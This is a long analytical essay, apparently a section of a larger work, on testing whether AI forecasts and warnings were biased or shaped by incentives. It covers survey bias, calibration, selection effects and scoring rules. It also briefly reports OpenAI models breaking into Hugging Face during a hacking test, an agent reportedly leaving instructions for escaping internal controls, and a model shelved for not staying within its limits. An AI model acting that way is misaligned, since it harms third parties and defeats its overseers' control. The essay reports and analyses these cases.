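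AI Impacts doubts that the problem affects AI researchers much. It argues that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001 percent would probably round it to 0 or 1 percent, not 5, but many researchers gave 10 percent or more. And if careful thought produced the tiny numbers, researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI should have given lower estimates than the rest, but theirs were similar or somewhat higher. These arguments are reasonable, but it would be better to test for the problem directly by asking a random half of AI Impacts' next respondents to answer in odds.

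The researchers' answers do contain a smaller inconsistency. In 2023, one random group estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 percent. Another random group estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10 percent. Loss of control is only one way AI might cause such a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. An event with a specific cause is easier to imagine, which often makes it seem more likely.

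Medians make such differences look larger than they are, because most people answer in round numbers. The median jumps from 5 to 10 percent once half the group gives 10 or more. In the 2024 survey, the median for all causes was 10 percent, double the 2023 figure. Portfolio reports that 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent across the three versions of the question, so a slightly different sample could have produced a lower median and a much less alarming headline.

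### A vote share read as a probability

Respondents who answer sensibly may still appear biased if someone misreads their answers. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23 percent chance.

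However, the panellists had estimated what percentage of the panel would say in December 2030 that each scenario came closest to reality. Critics objected that an expected share of votes is not a probability. For example, a candidate expected to win 55 percent of the vote may have a 90 percent chance of winning the election.

An expert who is certain that progress will be slow, but expects 23 percent of the panel to see it as rapid anyway, would answer 23 percent. So would an expert who thinks that rapid progress has a 23 percent chance and that everyone would recognise it. A scenario can also be the closest of three to what happened even if none of its specific feats occurred. The institute accepted the criticism and now reports that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Scoring the original figure as a probability of rapid progress would test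 a forecast that the experts did not make.

### Whether beliefs move too much or too little

Where people revise a probability over time, a test by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, published in 2021, can detect bias in how they respond to news. It uses the total squared movement of the forecast. If *p*₀ is the first probability, *p*₁ the next and so on until the outcome is known, then

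movement = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)² + (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² + …

For a rational forecaster, the movement should on average equal the initial uncertainty:

expected movement = *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)

For a forecast that starts at 30 percent, this is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the forecaster learns nothing until the outcome, the forecast has a 30 percent chance of rising by 0.7 and a 70 percent chance of falling by 0.3. The average squared movement is therefore 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

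Receiving some of the news early doesn't change the expected total. Suppose an early report is equally likely to raise the forecast from 30 percent to 60 percent or lower it to zero. The squared movement is 0.09 in both cases. At 60 percent, the forecaster should expect a further 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, but the forecast reaches 60 percent only half the time, so this adds 0.12 on average. The expected total is still 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.21.

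Too much movement suggests that people are overreacting, and too little suggests that they are reacting too slowly. A forecaster who goes from 30 to 60 percent and back twice before the outcome adds 0.36 to the total but ends up back at 30 percent. If a forecaster instead always creeps from 30 percent towards the truth in steps of 10 points, the movement is 7 × 0.01 = 0.07 when the event happens and 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 when it doesn't. Weighted by the 30 percent chance of the event, the average is about 0.04, far below 0.21. Because these steps all go the same way, anyone who noticed the pattern could predict the next one.

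A person who ignores all news until the outcome arrives will pass the test if their first estimates were sound. A person whose first estimates were poor can fail it without overreacting. For example, if events that they call 30 percent likely happen 60 percent of the time, and they learn nothing until the outcome, their average movement is 0.33. Movement also varies so much between questions that distinguishing an average of 0.26 from 0.21 would take about 50 independent questions.

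For a question that is still open, the evaluator compares the movement so far with the fall in uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*). For rational forecasters, the two should match on average. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Metaculus estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6 to 15 percent between summer 2022 and mid-2023. The squared movement was 0.008, but the uncertainty rose from 0.056 to 0.128 instead of falling. One episode does not prove bias, because rational forecasters sometimes become less certain, and the members of the crowd may have changed.

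In the AI Impacts surveys, the median date by which researchers expected machines to be able to do every task moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years earlier in the year that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers may have ignored years of progress and then overreacted, or the important news may have come all at once. The test can't distinguish these explanations because it needs repeated probabilities for the same event, and the surveys recorded median dates from different samples.

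Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and 11 dates moved later. Most of these tasks were already less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, one year is a tenth of a ten-year wait, while the wait for machines that can do everything fell by about a third. If better news about particular abilities had caused the larger change, we would expect the forecasts for those abilities to have changed more.

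### Whether stated confidence is justified

People can respond correctly to news and still be overconfident. To test for this, an evaluator asks them for ranges that should contain the result 80 percent of the time and counts how many do. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20 such ranges on independent questions, there is only about a 3 percent chance that 12 or fewer will contain the result. With five questions, two misses wouldn't be unusual.

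The AI Digest respondents came close to the target as a group, with 77 percent of their ranges containing the result. Many of them could still have been overconfident, since the average would be the same if half had scored 97 percent and the other half 57. The average also comes from only seven questions, all about the same year.

Disagreement among experts can reveal overconfidence before anyone knows the outcome. If five experts give 80 percent ranges that don't overlap, at most one range, or 20 percent of them, can contain the result. AI Impacts similarly says that researchers' predictions in its own surveys differ so widely that individual predictions must be fairly inaccurate on average, although the group's combined forecast might still be good.

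Many AI researchers may not realise how much their forecasts differ. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines will be able to do every task, 44 percent said "not much" and only 10 percent said "a lot". This is weak evidence because respondents may differ in what they count as "a lot". It would be better to ask respondents to estimate the range that contains the middle half of their colleagues' answers, because the organisers could check those estimates against the actual answers.

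### Who chose to answer

A group can also look biased when no member of it is, because people with certain views were more likely to answer. Let *w* be the share of researchers who are very worried about AI, *r* the response rate among them, and *s* the response rate among everyone else. Then

worried share of respondents = *wr* / (*wr* + (1 − *w*)*s*)

Suppose 20 percent of researchers are very worried. If 30 percent of the very worried researchers respond to a survey, compared with 10 percent of the others, they make up 43 percent of the respondents. The overall response rate would be 14 percent, close to the 15 percent that AI Impacts got in 2023.

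Müller and Bostrom's survey shows this selection effect. They invited four groups: participants in conferences on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of a Greek AI association, and 100 highly cited AI authors. The two researchers had organised or hosted the conferences, so those participants knew who was asking. In the general-intelligence group, 65 percent responded, and they gave an average probability of 24 percent that human-level AI would lead to an existential catastrophe. Only 10 percent of the Greek researchers responded, and their average was 6 percent. The published average across all groups was 18 percent, but weighting each group by the number of people invited instead of the number who answered would lower it to about 12 percent. The groups' median dates for human-level AI ranged only from 2040 to 2050, so selection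 can distort some answers much more than others.

AI Impacts has done more than most to limit self-selection. It wrote to every author it could reach, paid respondents and described the 2023 survey only as about "the future of AI progress". About 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions on extinction. The best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. They are unlikely to have taken part out of interest in the subject, and their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5 percent.

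Some imbalances would bias the results in the other direction. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia responded at 84 percent of the average rate. Those who did respond expected machines that could do every task to arrive 11 years earlier than other respondents did, and gave higher estimates of the risk. According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey's organisers thought researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less at the conferences from which the survey drew its names.

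However, a survey with a 10 percent response rate can establish very little without assumptions about the people who didn't respond. If 51 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5 to 95 percent. The extremes are implausible, but ruling them out requires evidence like AI Impacts' comparison of more and less interested respondents.

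Selection is much stronger in interviews and open forecasting sites. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda at 10 percent or more. Palisade says that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety team members are overrepresented. The interviews therefore show that some insiders are very worried, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

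In summer 2022 the Metaculus crowd put the risk of a global catastrophe at 30 percent, while the tournament's superforecasters gave 9 percent on a very similar question. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Metaculus may attract people who already worry about existential risk. If so, the gap partly reflects who joined each group, and an evaluator would be wrong to attribute all of it to superforecasters' complacency or Metaculus users' alarmism.

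### AI and the 2024 elections

The 2024 elections are a good test of these ideas because many people expected AI to do serious harm and researchers later looked for it. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey of about 1,500 experts, who ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. In an Elon University poll that spring, 78 percent of American adults thought abuses of AI were likely to affect the outcome of the presidential election.

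The most visible fears about AI in elections did not come true. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, video or audio) collected by the magazine *WIRED*. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and concluded that people could have made similar deceptive content cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted 16 viral AI fakes during the British general election campaign and 11 in the European and French elections combined, and found no evidence that they measurably affected the results. In a 2025 review, the misinformation researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued that fears about AI and elections had been exaggerated, partly because political persuasion is difficult whatever technology a campaign uses.

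The public may err partly because people think others are more gullible than they are. Altay and the cognitive scientist Alberto Acerbi surveyed about 600 people each in Britain and the United States. The strongest predictor of how dangerous people considered misinformation was how much more vulnerable to it they thought others were than themselves, especially people outside their friends and family.

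The belief that others are more vulnerable than oneself is wrong for a representative group as a whole, however dangerous misinformation really is. If everyone rates their own vulnerability at 3 out of 10 and the average person's at 6, the ratings can't all be right, because the group's ratings of themselves average 3. But people may have underestimated their own vulnerability rather than overestimated everyone else's. Altay and Acerbi also found a correlation, which doesn't show that the belief caused the alarm. And people don't underrate others in every setting, since the experts who forecast the laboratory trial overrated what novices could do.

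Those who issued the warnings can reply that this kind of harm is hard to detect. A count of viral fakes leaves out private messages and anything that researchers failed to recognise as AI. If deepfakes moved 0.3 percent of voters, a poll of 1,000 people could not detect the shift, because its margin of error is about 3 percentage points, yet the shift could decide a close election. The experts in the World Economic Forum survey also ranked misinformation in general over two years, so the small number of AI fakes does not refute them. This is a weaker defence of people who expected an obvious effect in 2024, and the difficulty of detecting harm is not evidence that it occurred.

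The election studies also provide little evidence about persuasion by chatbots, because most of the fakes were images, video and audio rather than conversations. In experiments published in 2025 by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training the models specifically to persuade made them up to 51 percent more persuasive, although the methods that worked best also tended to make their claims less accurate. The participants had agreed to have a conversation, whereas a political campaign would first have to get voters to start one and keep reading. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that the models can persuade people, but much weaker evidence about how they would affect an election. Someone who warned about both deepfakes and chatbots in 2024 may have overestimated the danger from deepfakes and still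 be right about chatbots.

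## Testing whether incentives shaped what was said

The tests for bias assume that people say what they believe, but people with something to gain or lose may not. Before blaming a wrong forecast on incentives, an evaluator therefore has to find out what the forecaster privately believed. Arguments about AI warnings often only identify a motive, which is usually much easier to find than a private belief.

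### Who gains from a warning, and who loses

When an AI company calls its model dangerous, it also tells investors that the model is powerful. The statement may attract attention, or persuade governments to adopt rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But it may also frighten customers, invite regulation or oblige the company to stop work. Under OpenAI's safety policy, for example, the company will halt development of any model with "critical" capabilities until it has specified suitable safeguards. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts thought the attack showed critical capability, and that OpenAI did not respond when asked whether the attack did. Saying yes could have obliged the company to halt development.

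Other people who speak about AI have stakes too.

| Speaker | Possible gains from alarm | Possible gains from reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Investment, attention, rules that hold back rivals | Sales, less regulation, freedom to release models |
| Safety researchers and campaigners | Grants, influence, recruits | Access to companies and jobs at them |
| Makers of open models, and their suppliers | Demand for open models as defensive tools | Fewer limits on what they can publish |
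| Security vendors | Sales of protective products | Customers who trust the products they already have |
| Journalists and commentators | Worried readers | Readers who are tired of being worried |

One company can have interests on both sides. After the Hugging Face attack, the chip maker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open security tools, which Platformer describes as mostly a lobbying effort. An Nvidia-led coalition also published a letter defending open models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI signed the letter, although it has reportedly lobbied in Washington for restrictions on Chinese open models. Platformer's author also has a stake, which he discloses, because his fiancé works at Anthropic.

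### Forecasters who want to look well informed

People can distort a forecast even when they don't care what anyone does in response to it. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) models forecasters who want a reputation for good information and forecasters who want to win a contest. The two motives distort forecasts in opposite directions.

Suppose the public consensus is that the best score on some AI test next year will be 40 percent. A forecaster also has a private clue that points to 60. If the clue is *r* times as reliable as the consensus, the honest forecast is

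*w* × clue + (1 − *w*) × consensus, where *w* = *r*/(1 + *r*)

Reliability here means precision, or 1 divided by the variance. If the clue and the consensus are equally reliable, *r* is 1, *w* is one-half and the honest forecast is 50.

Now suppose the audience expects honesty and will judge the forecaster by how close the private clue was to the result. If the forecaster says 50, people can work out that the clue was 60. The forecaster expects the result to be 50, and so expects the clue to look 10 points off. If the forecaster says 45 instead, people will infer a clue of 50, which matches the expected result. Shading the forecast towards the consensus, which is called herding, therefore makes the forecaster look better informed.

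This trick stops working once the audience expects it. In the model, forecasters can then convincingly communicate the direction of their clue but not its size, so their forecasts become less precise rather than consistently too close to the consensus. Wanting a good reputation may explain some of the vagueness in public statements about AI, but nobody seems to have tested this.

A contest in which the most accurate forecaster takes the whole prize has the opposite effect. Many rivals will give answers near the consensus. By moving slightly away from 50 towards 60, a contestant gives up very little chance of being right and has fewer people to share the prize with. In the version of the model set out by Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, a contestant in a very large contest gives the private clue a weight of

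(√(*r*² + 4*r*) − *r*) / 2

When *r* is 1, the weight is 0.62 instead of 0.5, and the forecast is about 52 instead of 50.

Marinovic and colleagues applied the model to 1,318 forecasts of American economic growth that *Business Week* collected between 1972 and 2004. They estimate that the forecasters should have given their private information a weight of 0.13, but gave it 0.27. The formula for a pure contest gives 0.32, so the forecasters behaved more like contestants than like people protecting a reputation. But the researchers acknowledge that overconfidence would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the published numbers alone whether a forecaster was sincere or exaggerated on purpose.

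Laboratory experiments can vary the incentives directly. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani rewarded participants for appearing well informed. As the theory predicts, participants were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain and when the people judging them assumed they were honest. The theory did not predict two other patterns in the results.

In the basic model, neither reputation nor competition makes forecasts too high or too low on average. Errors run consistently in one direction only if somebody rewards that direction. Marinovic and colleagues cite evidence that stock analysts who made more optimistic forecasts went on to have better careers, even after allowing for accuracy. An AI researcher whose funding depends on public alarm could face a similar incentive, as could a company spokesperson whose job is to reassure.

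### Fearing a missed danger more than a false alarm

Forecasters may also lean in one direction because some mistakes cost them more than others. A security official who fails to predict an attack may lose their job, while one who predicts an attack that never comes may only lose some credibility. Let *a* be the cost of each point by which a forecast is too low, and *b* the cost of each point by which it is too high. The cheapest forecast on average is the value that the outcome has a probability of

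*a* / (*a* + *b*)

of falling below. If a forecast that is too low costs four times as much per point, this probability is 80 percent. An official whose best guess is a score of 50, but who sees a one-in-five chance of a score above 58, should then say 58.

The official may have given a safe planning figure when the audience wanted a best guess. The easiest way to prevent this confusion is to ask for both numbers. If only one is on record, an evaluator can check how often outcomes fell below the forecasts. If that happened in 80 percent of many independent forecasts, the official may have been deliberately giving safe planning figures, but may also have sincerely overestimated the danger.

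The evaluator can separate the two explanations by checking whether the errors depend on something the forecaster knew at the time. If the forecaster's incentives stay the same, forecasts should be too high about 80 percent of the time in every kind of period. If they are too high 95 percent of the time after frightening news but only 65 percent of the time in quiet months, fixed incentives can't be the whole explanation, and the forecaster may be overreacting to news.

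*Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer, 2005) showed how to infer from a series of forecasts how a forecaster would have to weigh predicting too high against predicting too low for the forecasts to be rational. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) applied the method to 108 professional forecasters of American economic growth, each with at least 20 quarterly forecasts. On average, 90 of the 108 forecast too little growth. A standard test that treats both errors as equally bad rejected rationality for 29 forecasters. When the test allowed unequal weights, the rejection rate fell to about 5 percent, which is what chance alone would produce, and only a modest inequality was needed.

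That does not prove the forecasters were rational, because the test has little power to detect irrationality in such short records. The problem is worse for AI, where few people have made even 20 scored forecasts. An evaluator who can freely choose how bad each kind of mistake is for the forecaster could excuse almost any record of false alarms, so that choice needs independent evidence, such as how the forecaster's employer treats each kind of mistake.

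### Public and confidential answers

The most direct test compares what a person says in public with what they say in confidence. If a company scientist tells reporters that a danger has a 30 percent chance of happening but writes 5 percent in a confidential survey, the gap is evidence that incentives distorted the public estimate. If the scientist says 30 percent both times, they may still be wrong, but they are probably sincere.

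The Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running survey in economics, withholds participants' names but gives each a code number so that researchers can follow their answers over time. Marinovic and colleagues point out that forecasters often submit the same figures they have already prepared for publication. Writing a second forecast takes effort, and an organiser might notice if it differed from the published one. A match between the two is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it seems. When the researchers compared this survey with one that published names, the anonymous forecasts were more spread out, the opposite of what we'd expect if public competition were the main cause of exaggeration.

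For AI, the nearest equivalent compares groups. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes an anonymous survey of American national security professionals. Of the 42 who completed its cybersecurity section, 93 percent supported mandatory rules to reduce cyber risks from AI. The institute says the survey's strong support for regulation has not led to broad public calls for it. That might mean people are holding back, but nobody compared each respondent's answers with their own public statements. Staying silent is also different from saying something one does not believe, and some officials may not be free to comment. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules.

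### Paying people to be honest

Organisers can also try to make honesty profitable. Under the Brier score, someone who believes an event has probability *p* but says *q* should expect a score that is worse by

(*q* − *p*)²

The scientist who believes 5 percent but says 30 adds 0.25², or 0.0625, to their expected penalty by exaggerating. If a survey paid $100 for a perfect score and deducted $100 times the Brier score, exaggerating would cost the scientist $6.25 on average, which is negligible to someone who owns $1 million in shares of the company. Small payments can encourage people to think harder, but they can't outweigh large stakes.

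They also require an outcome, and some important questions have none, such as whether an employee privately considers the company's safety tests adequate. For these, Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, devised a scoring rule in which people give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. An answer earns

ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is an average of everyone's predictions. If 30 percent of employees answer that the tests are inadequate, but the group predicted 20 percent, each of them earns ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The others earn ln(70/80), or about −0.13. People receive separate points for the accuracy of their predictions.

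The rule works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who thinks the tests are inadequate will usually expect "inadequate" to be a more common answer than the rest of the group expects. They should therefore expect that answer to earn a good score, even if they know they are in the minority.

The mathematical argument assumes a large group with similar starting assumptions, in which everyone else answers honestly. Colleagues who agree beforehand to give the company line could defeat the method. Respondents also have to trust the organisers' promise that honesty is in their interest, since few will check the mathematics themselves. The method can only reveal what people sincerely think, which may be wrong.

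### What a company says internally

Documents written for colleagues often reveal beliefs that public statements don't. In the best-known example, from climate science, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared global warming projections recorded by scientists at Exxon, later ExxonMobil, between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Their 2023 paper in *Science* judged 63 to 83 percent of the projections accurate, while the company's public statements had stressed the uncertainty of climate science. In an earlier study, Supran and Oreskes found that about 80 percent of the company's internal documents acknowledged human-caused climate change. Of its newspaper advertorials, 12 percent acknowledged it and 81 percent expressed doubt.

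This evidence is unusually strong because Exxon's scientists had the information and judged it well, so neither ignorance nor bias on their part explains what the company told the public. But people in a large company hold different views, so to show that someone knowingly misled the public, an evaluator has to show that whoever approved the advertorials knew about the projections. Mobil placed many of the advertorials before it merged with Exxon in 1999, while much of the early research was Exxon's.

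People outside the AI companies have no comparable archive, only leaked fragments. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport cites a *Financial Times* report that people had warned OpenAI its approach to training and testing could lead to a hacking incident, and that staff were "unsurprised" by the one at Hugging Face. Platformer quotes a Reuters report in which unnamed sources said an OpenAI agent had left instructions for escaping the company's internal controls. If these reports are accurate, some insiders knew about risks before the public did, which is the opposite of exaggerating them. But leaks are a selected sample, because insiders rarely tell reporters about tests that went well.

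### People with different stakes

If two groups know the same things but have different interests, a difference between their forecasts may come from incentives. The leaders of AI companies expect more of AI than most experts do. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. In May he said AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed later that year, expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2 percent by 2030. That is less than the 6.8 percent the past trend would suggest, but far from the job losses Amodei warned of.

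This test doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of incentives, because the two groups differ in other ways. Company leaders see models that the panel can't, and people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to start AI companies. The panel may also be the one that's wrong, as it was about the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro.

Comparing groups within the panel removes some of these problems. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, policy experts and AI industry employees. Of 408 comparisons between groups, 32 (7.8 percent) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent. Industry employees therefore had roughly the same expectations as economists, who mostly have no stake in AI companies.

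This result counts against the idea that working in the industry is enough to inflate a forecast. It is weaker evidence about chief executives, because only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for the five leading companies, and their survey answers don't affect anyone's investment, as a chief executive's public forecast might. A better test would be to ask company leaders to answer the panel's questions in confidence.

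Forecasters can also misjudge other people's incentives, which helps explain why respondents to the AI Digest survey underestimated the best score on Cybench, the set of security competition tasks. Companies published high scores, but when Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents gave, it found that many had expected companies not to, because such scores would attract scrutiny by suggesting an ability to carry out cyberattacks.

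The respondents identified a plausible motive but overestimated its effect. The question was about the best published score, so a single company could settle it by publishing. If each of five companies had independently had an 80 percent chance of staying silent, the chance that all five did so would have been 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Rivalry also makes companies less likely to stay silent, because a high score attracts customers as well as critics. But companies may still have withheld other results, and outsiders can't count those.

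### When the stakes change

A sudden change in someone's stakes makes a better test, provided the facts they are talking about stay the same. Marinovic and colleagues cite a study of mergers between brokerage firms. The mergers changed how many analysts competed to cover the same companies, and forecasts tended to be less biased when more analysts competed.

A similar case became public in May 2024, when the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The terms also barred them from mentioning the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of *AI 2027*, refused to sign. According to *The New York Times*, his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After the reports, OpenAI apologised, said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares,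 and released former employees from the terms.

In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not to punish employees who go public when other channels fail. They argued that whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mostly cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

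The letter appeared soon after OpenAI dropped its terms, but the timing doesn't show how much criticism the terms had prevented. The reports had also drawn attention to the subject, and Google DeepMind's staff had never been bound by OpenAI's agreements. A stronger test would measure how often former OpenAI employees criticised the company before and after May 2024, and compare the change with that among people who had left other AI companies. The agreements show that former employees' silence before that date was poor evidence that they were satisfied. They also show that a company can have a strong incentive to suppress warnings, which people who argue that danger is good for business tend to leave out.

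### Actions that cost something

Anyone can say that a model is dangerous, but cancelling its release costs money. To judge how much such an action reveals, let *C* be its cost to the company, *B* the publicity and other benefits it brings, and *D* the damage that the company expects to avoid. The company gains by acting when

*B* + *D* > *C*

For a company that privately sees no danger, *D* is zero, so it acts only if *B* is greater than *C*. Suppose a delay costs $2 billion and brings publicity worth $500 million. Only a company that expects to avoid at least $1.5 billion in damage would delay. If the publicity were worth $3 billion, a company that saw no danger would delay too, so we could not infer from the delay whether a company saw danger.

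By this measure, OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 revealed little, because the company had hardly any language-model revenue to lose in 2019. Its decisions in 2026 cost it more. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in August in some training of its latest models, and a hold on its largest planned training run until the end of that month. The Associated Press reported that the company paused training of its latest models again in September. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given.

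Publicity alone could justify a two-week pause. It is a weaker explanation for shelving a new model while rivals are releasing theirs, particularly as the public learned about it from a newspaper rather than a launch event. But nobody outside OpenAI knows *C*, and *D* includes lawsuits, fines and lost customers as well as harm to the public. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI thought the model had a serious problem, and weaker evidence that it feared a catastrophe.

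Leaders of AI companies can sincerely warn that their systems are dangerous and still keep building them, though some critics argue that they would stop if they meant what they said. A leader may believe that the danger is real but also, perhaps self-servingly, that a less careful rival would go ahead anyway, so stopping would hurt the company a great deal and prevent very little.

### Does danger sell?

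These arguments appear in the dispute over the Hugging Face attack. In The Guardian's *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun argues that OpenAI has run the same publicity campaign since GPT-2, announcing that its technology is dangerous, which investors take to mean that it is powerful. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, five months after the GPT-2 announcement. Thickstun thinks OpenAI now also wants a special regulatory status that would let only companies like itself possess the strongest AI. He worries that this would leave defenders worse off. When Hugging Face investigated the attack, it couldn't use leading American models because of their safety restrictions and had to rely on an open Chinese model.

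Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, calls the story of models "going rogue" convenient, because it makes them look unstoppable and distracts from OpenAI's failure to follow basic engineering practice. Newport also blames carelessness. He writes that the models were being tested on hacking, so it was no surprise that they hacked something. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison (2026) quotes, believes an open model from 2025 could have done much the same with the right software around it.

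These critics agree that OpenAI is not a reliable source on what happened, but their explanations don't fit together very well. If a year-old open model could have carried out the attack, the attack is a poor advertisement for OpenAI's newest model. Khlaaf and Newport also accept that the break-in happened. They object to how OpenAI and the press explained it, and that objection needs separate evidence.

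Platformer replies that nobody would choose this kind of publicity. OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for several days, and ended up with law enforcement involved. Platformer compares the marketing theory with the claim that climate scientists are motivated only by money. It also considers a more moderate version, in which OpenAI did not plan the incident but benefits from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power. It doubts that this benefit could outweigh the harm to OpenAI of having a product that might attack other companies.

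The comparison with climate denial is weaker than it looks, because independent scientists around the world can check one another's temperature records, while OpenAI at first controlled most of the evidence about its own models. Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI is also weak evidence that warnings attract investment. Microsoft may have invested because GPT-2 wrote well, and perhaps would have done so without any warning. Showing that warnings attract investment would require comparing how investors responded to similar models launched with and without alarming statements.

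The order of events also limits what OpenAI could have gained. Hugging Face announced the break-in first, without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted its part the following week. By then the attack was public and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI, so the company had more control over how it described the attack than over whether people heard about it. The usual incentive after a security failure is to say nothing, and a researcher quoted by Scientific American (2026) thought that some companies might have been less forthcoming than the two involved.

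### Why a motive doesn't make a claim false

The value of a warning as evidence depends on how likely the speaker would have been to give it if there were no danger. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a danger is real, and that the speaker would warn of it 90 percent of the time if it were. The table shows how likely the evaluator should think the danger is after hearing the warning.

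| Chance of a warning if there is no danger | Probability that the danger is real, after a warning |
|---|---|
| 10% (little to gain from warning) | 69% |
| 60% (much to gain) | 27% |
| 90% (would warn regardless) | 20% |

A strong motive to warn can make the warning worthless as evidence, but the probability of danger then returns to its original 20 percent. It would fall below that only if the speaker were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was. Proof that OpenAI profits from alarm is therefore a reason to ignore its warnings and look for other evidence, not to conclude that its models are safe.

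The same reasoning applies to reassurance. Exxon had a financial interest in playing down global warming, but its advertorials were false because they contradicted the temperature record. Likewise, Nvidia's interest in selling chips doesn't refute its argument that open models help defenders.

Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight, because the speaker would rarely make them if they were untrue. Hugging Face, for example, stores other developers' models and data, so it had little to gain from announcing to them that an intruder had got in.

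## Dividing one miss among several causes

In the same forecast, a forecaster can lack information, misjudge the information they have, and report something other than what they believe. An evaluator who finds evidence of one cause therefore still has to work out how much of the miss it explains.

### Four gaps that add up to the miss

Suppose a company scientist says publicly that there is a 10 percent chance of an AI system passing a test of some dangerous capability by December, and a system passes. The miss is 90 percentage points. Dividing it up takes three more numbers:

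- *A*, the best forecast anyone could have made from all the information that existed that day, public or private
- *K*, the best forecast from what the scientist knew
- *B*, what the scientist privately believed

Then

outcome − public claim = (outcome − *A*) + (*A* − *K*) + (*K* − *B*) + (*B* − public claim)

This formula is an illustration, not an established method, but it holds for any numbers because *A*, *K* and *B* cancel out. Suppose *A* is 60 percent, *K* is 35 percent and *B* is 20 percent.

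| Gap | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseeable | 1 − 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Missing information | 0.60 − 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Misjudgement | 0.35 − 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Incentives | 0.20 − 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Whole miss | 1 − 0.10 | 0.90 |

If no system had passed, the unforeseeable gap would have been −0.60 and the whole miss only −0.10. The public claim would have had a Brier score of 0.01 instead of 0.81. Probably nobody would have investigated it, even though the other three gaps would have been the same. Gaps can also cancel out. If the scientist had exaggerated and said 35 percent, the incentive gap would have been −0.15, and the public would have heard the best forecast that the scientist's information allowed.

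A Brier score is harder to divide. If the chance given all the information is 60 percent, the expected score of a claim *c* is

0.24 + (0.60 − *c*)²

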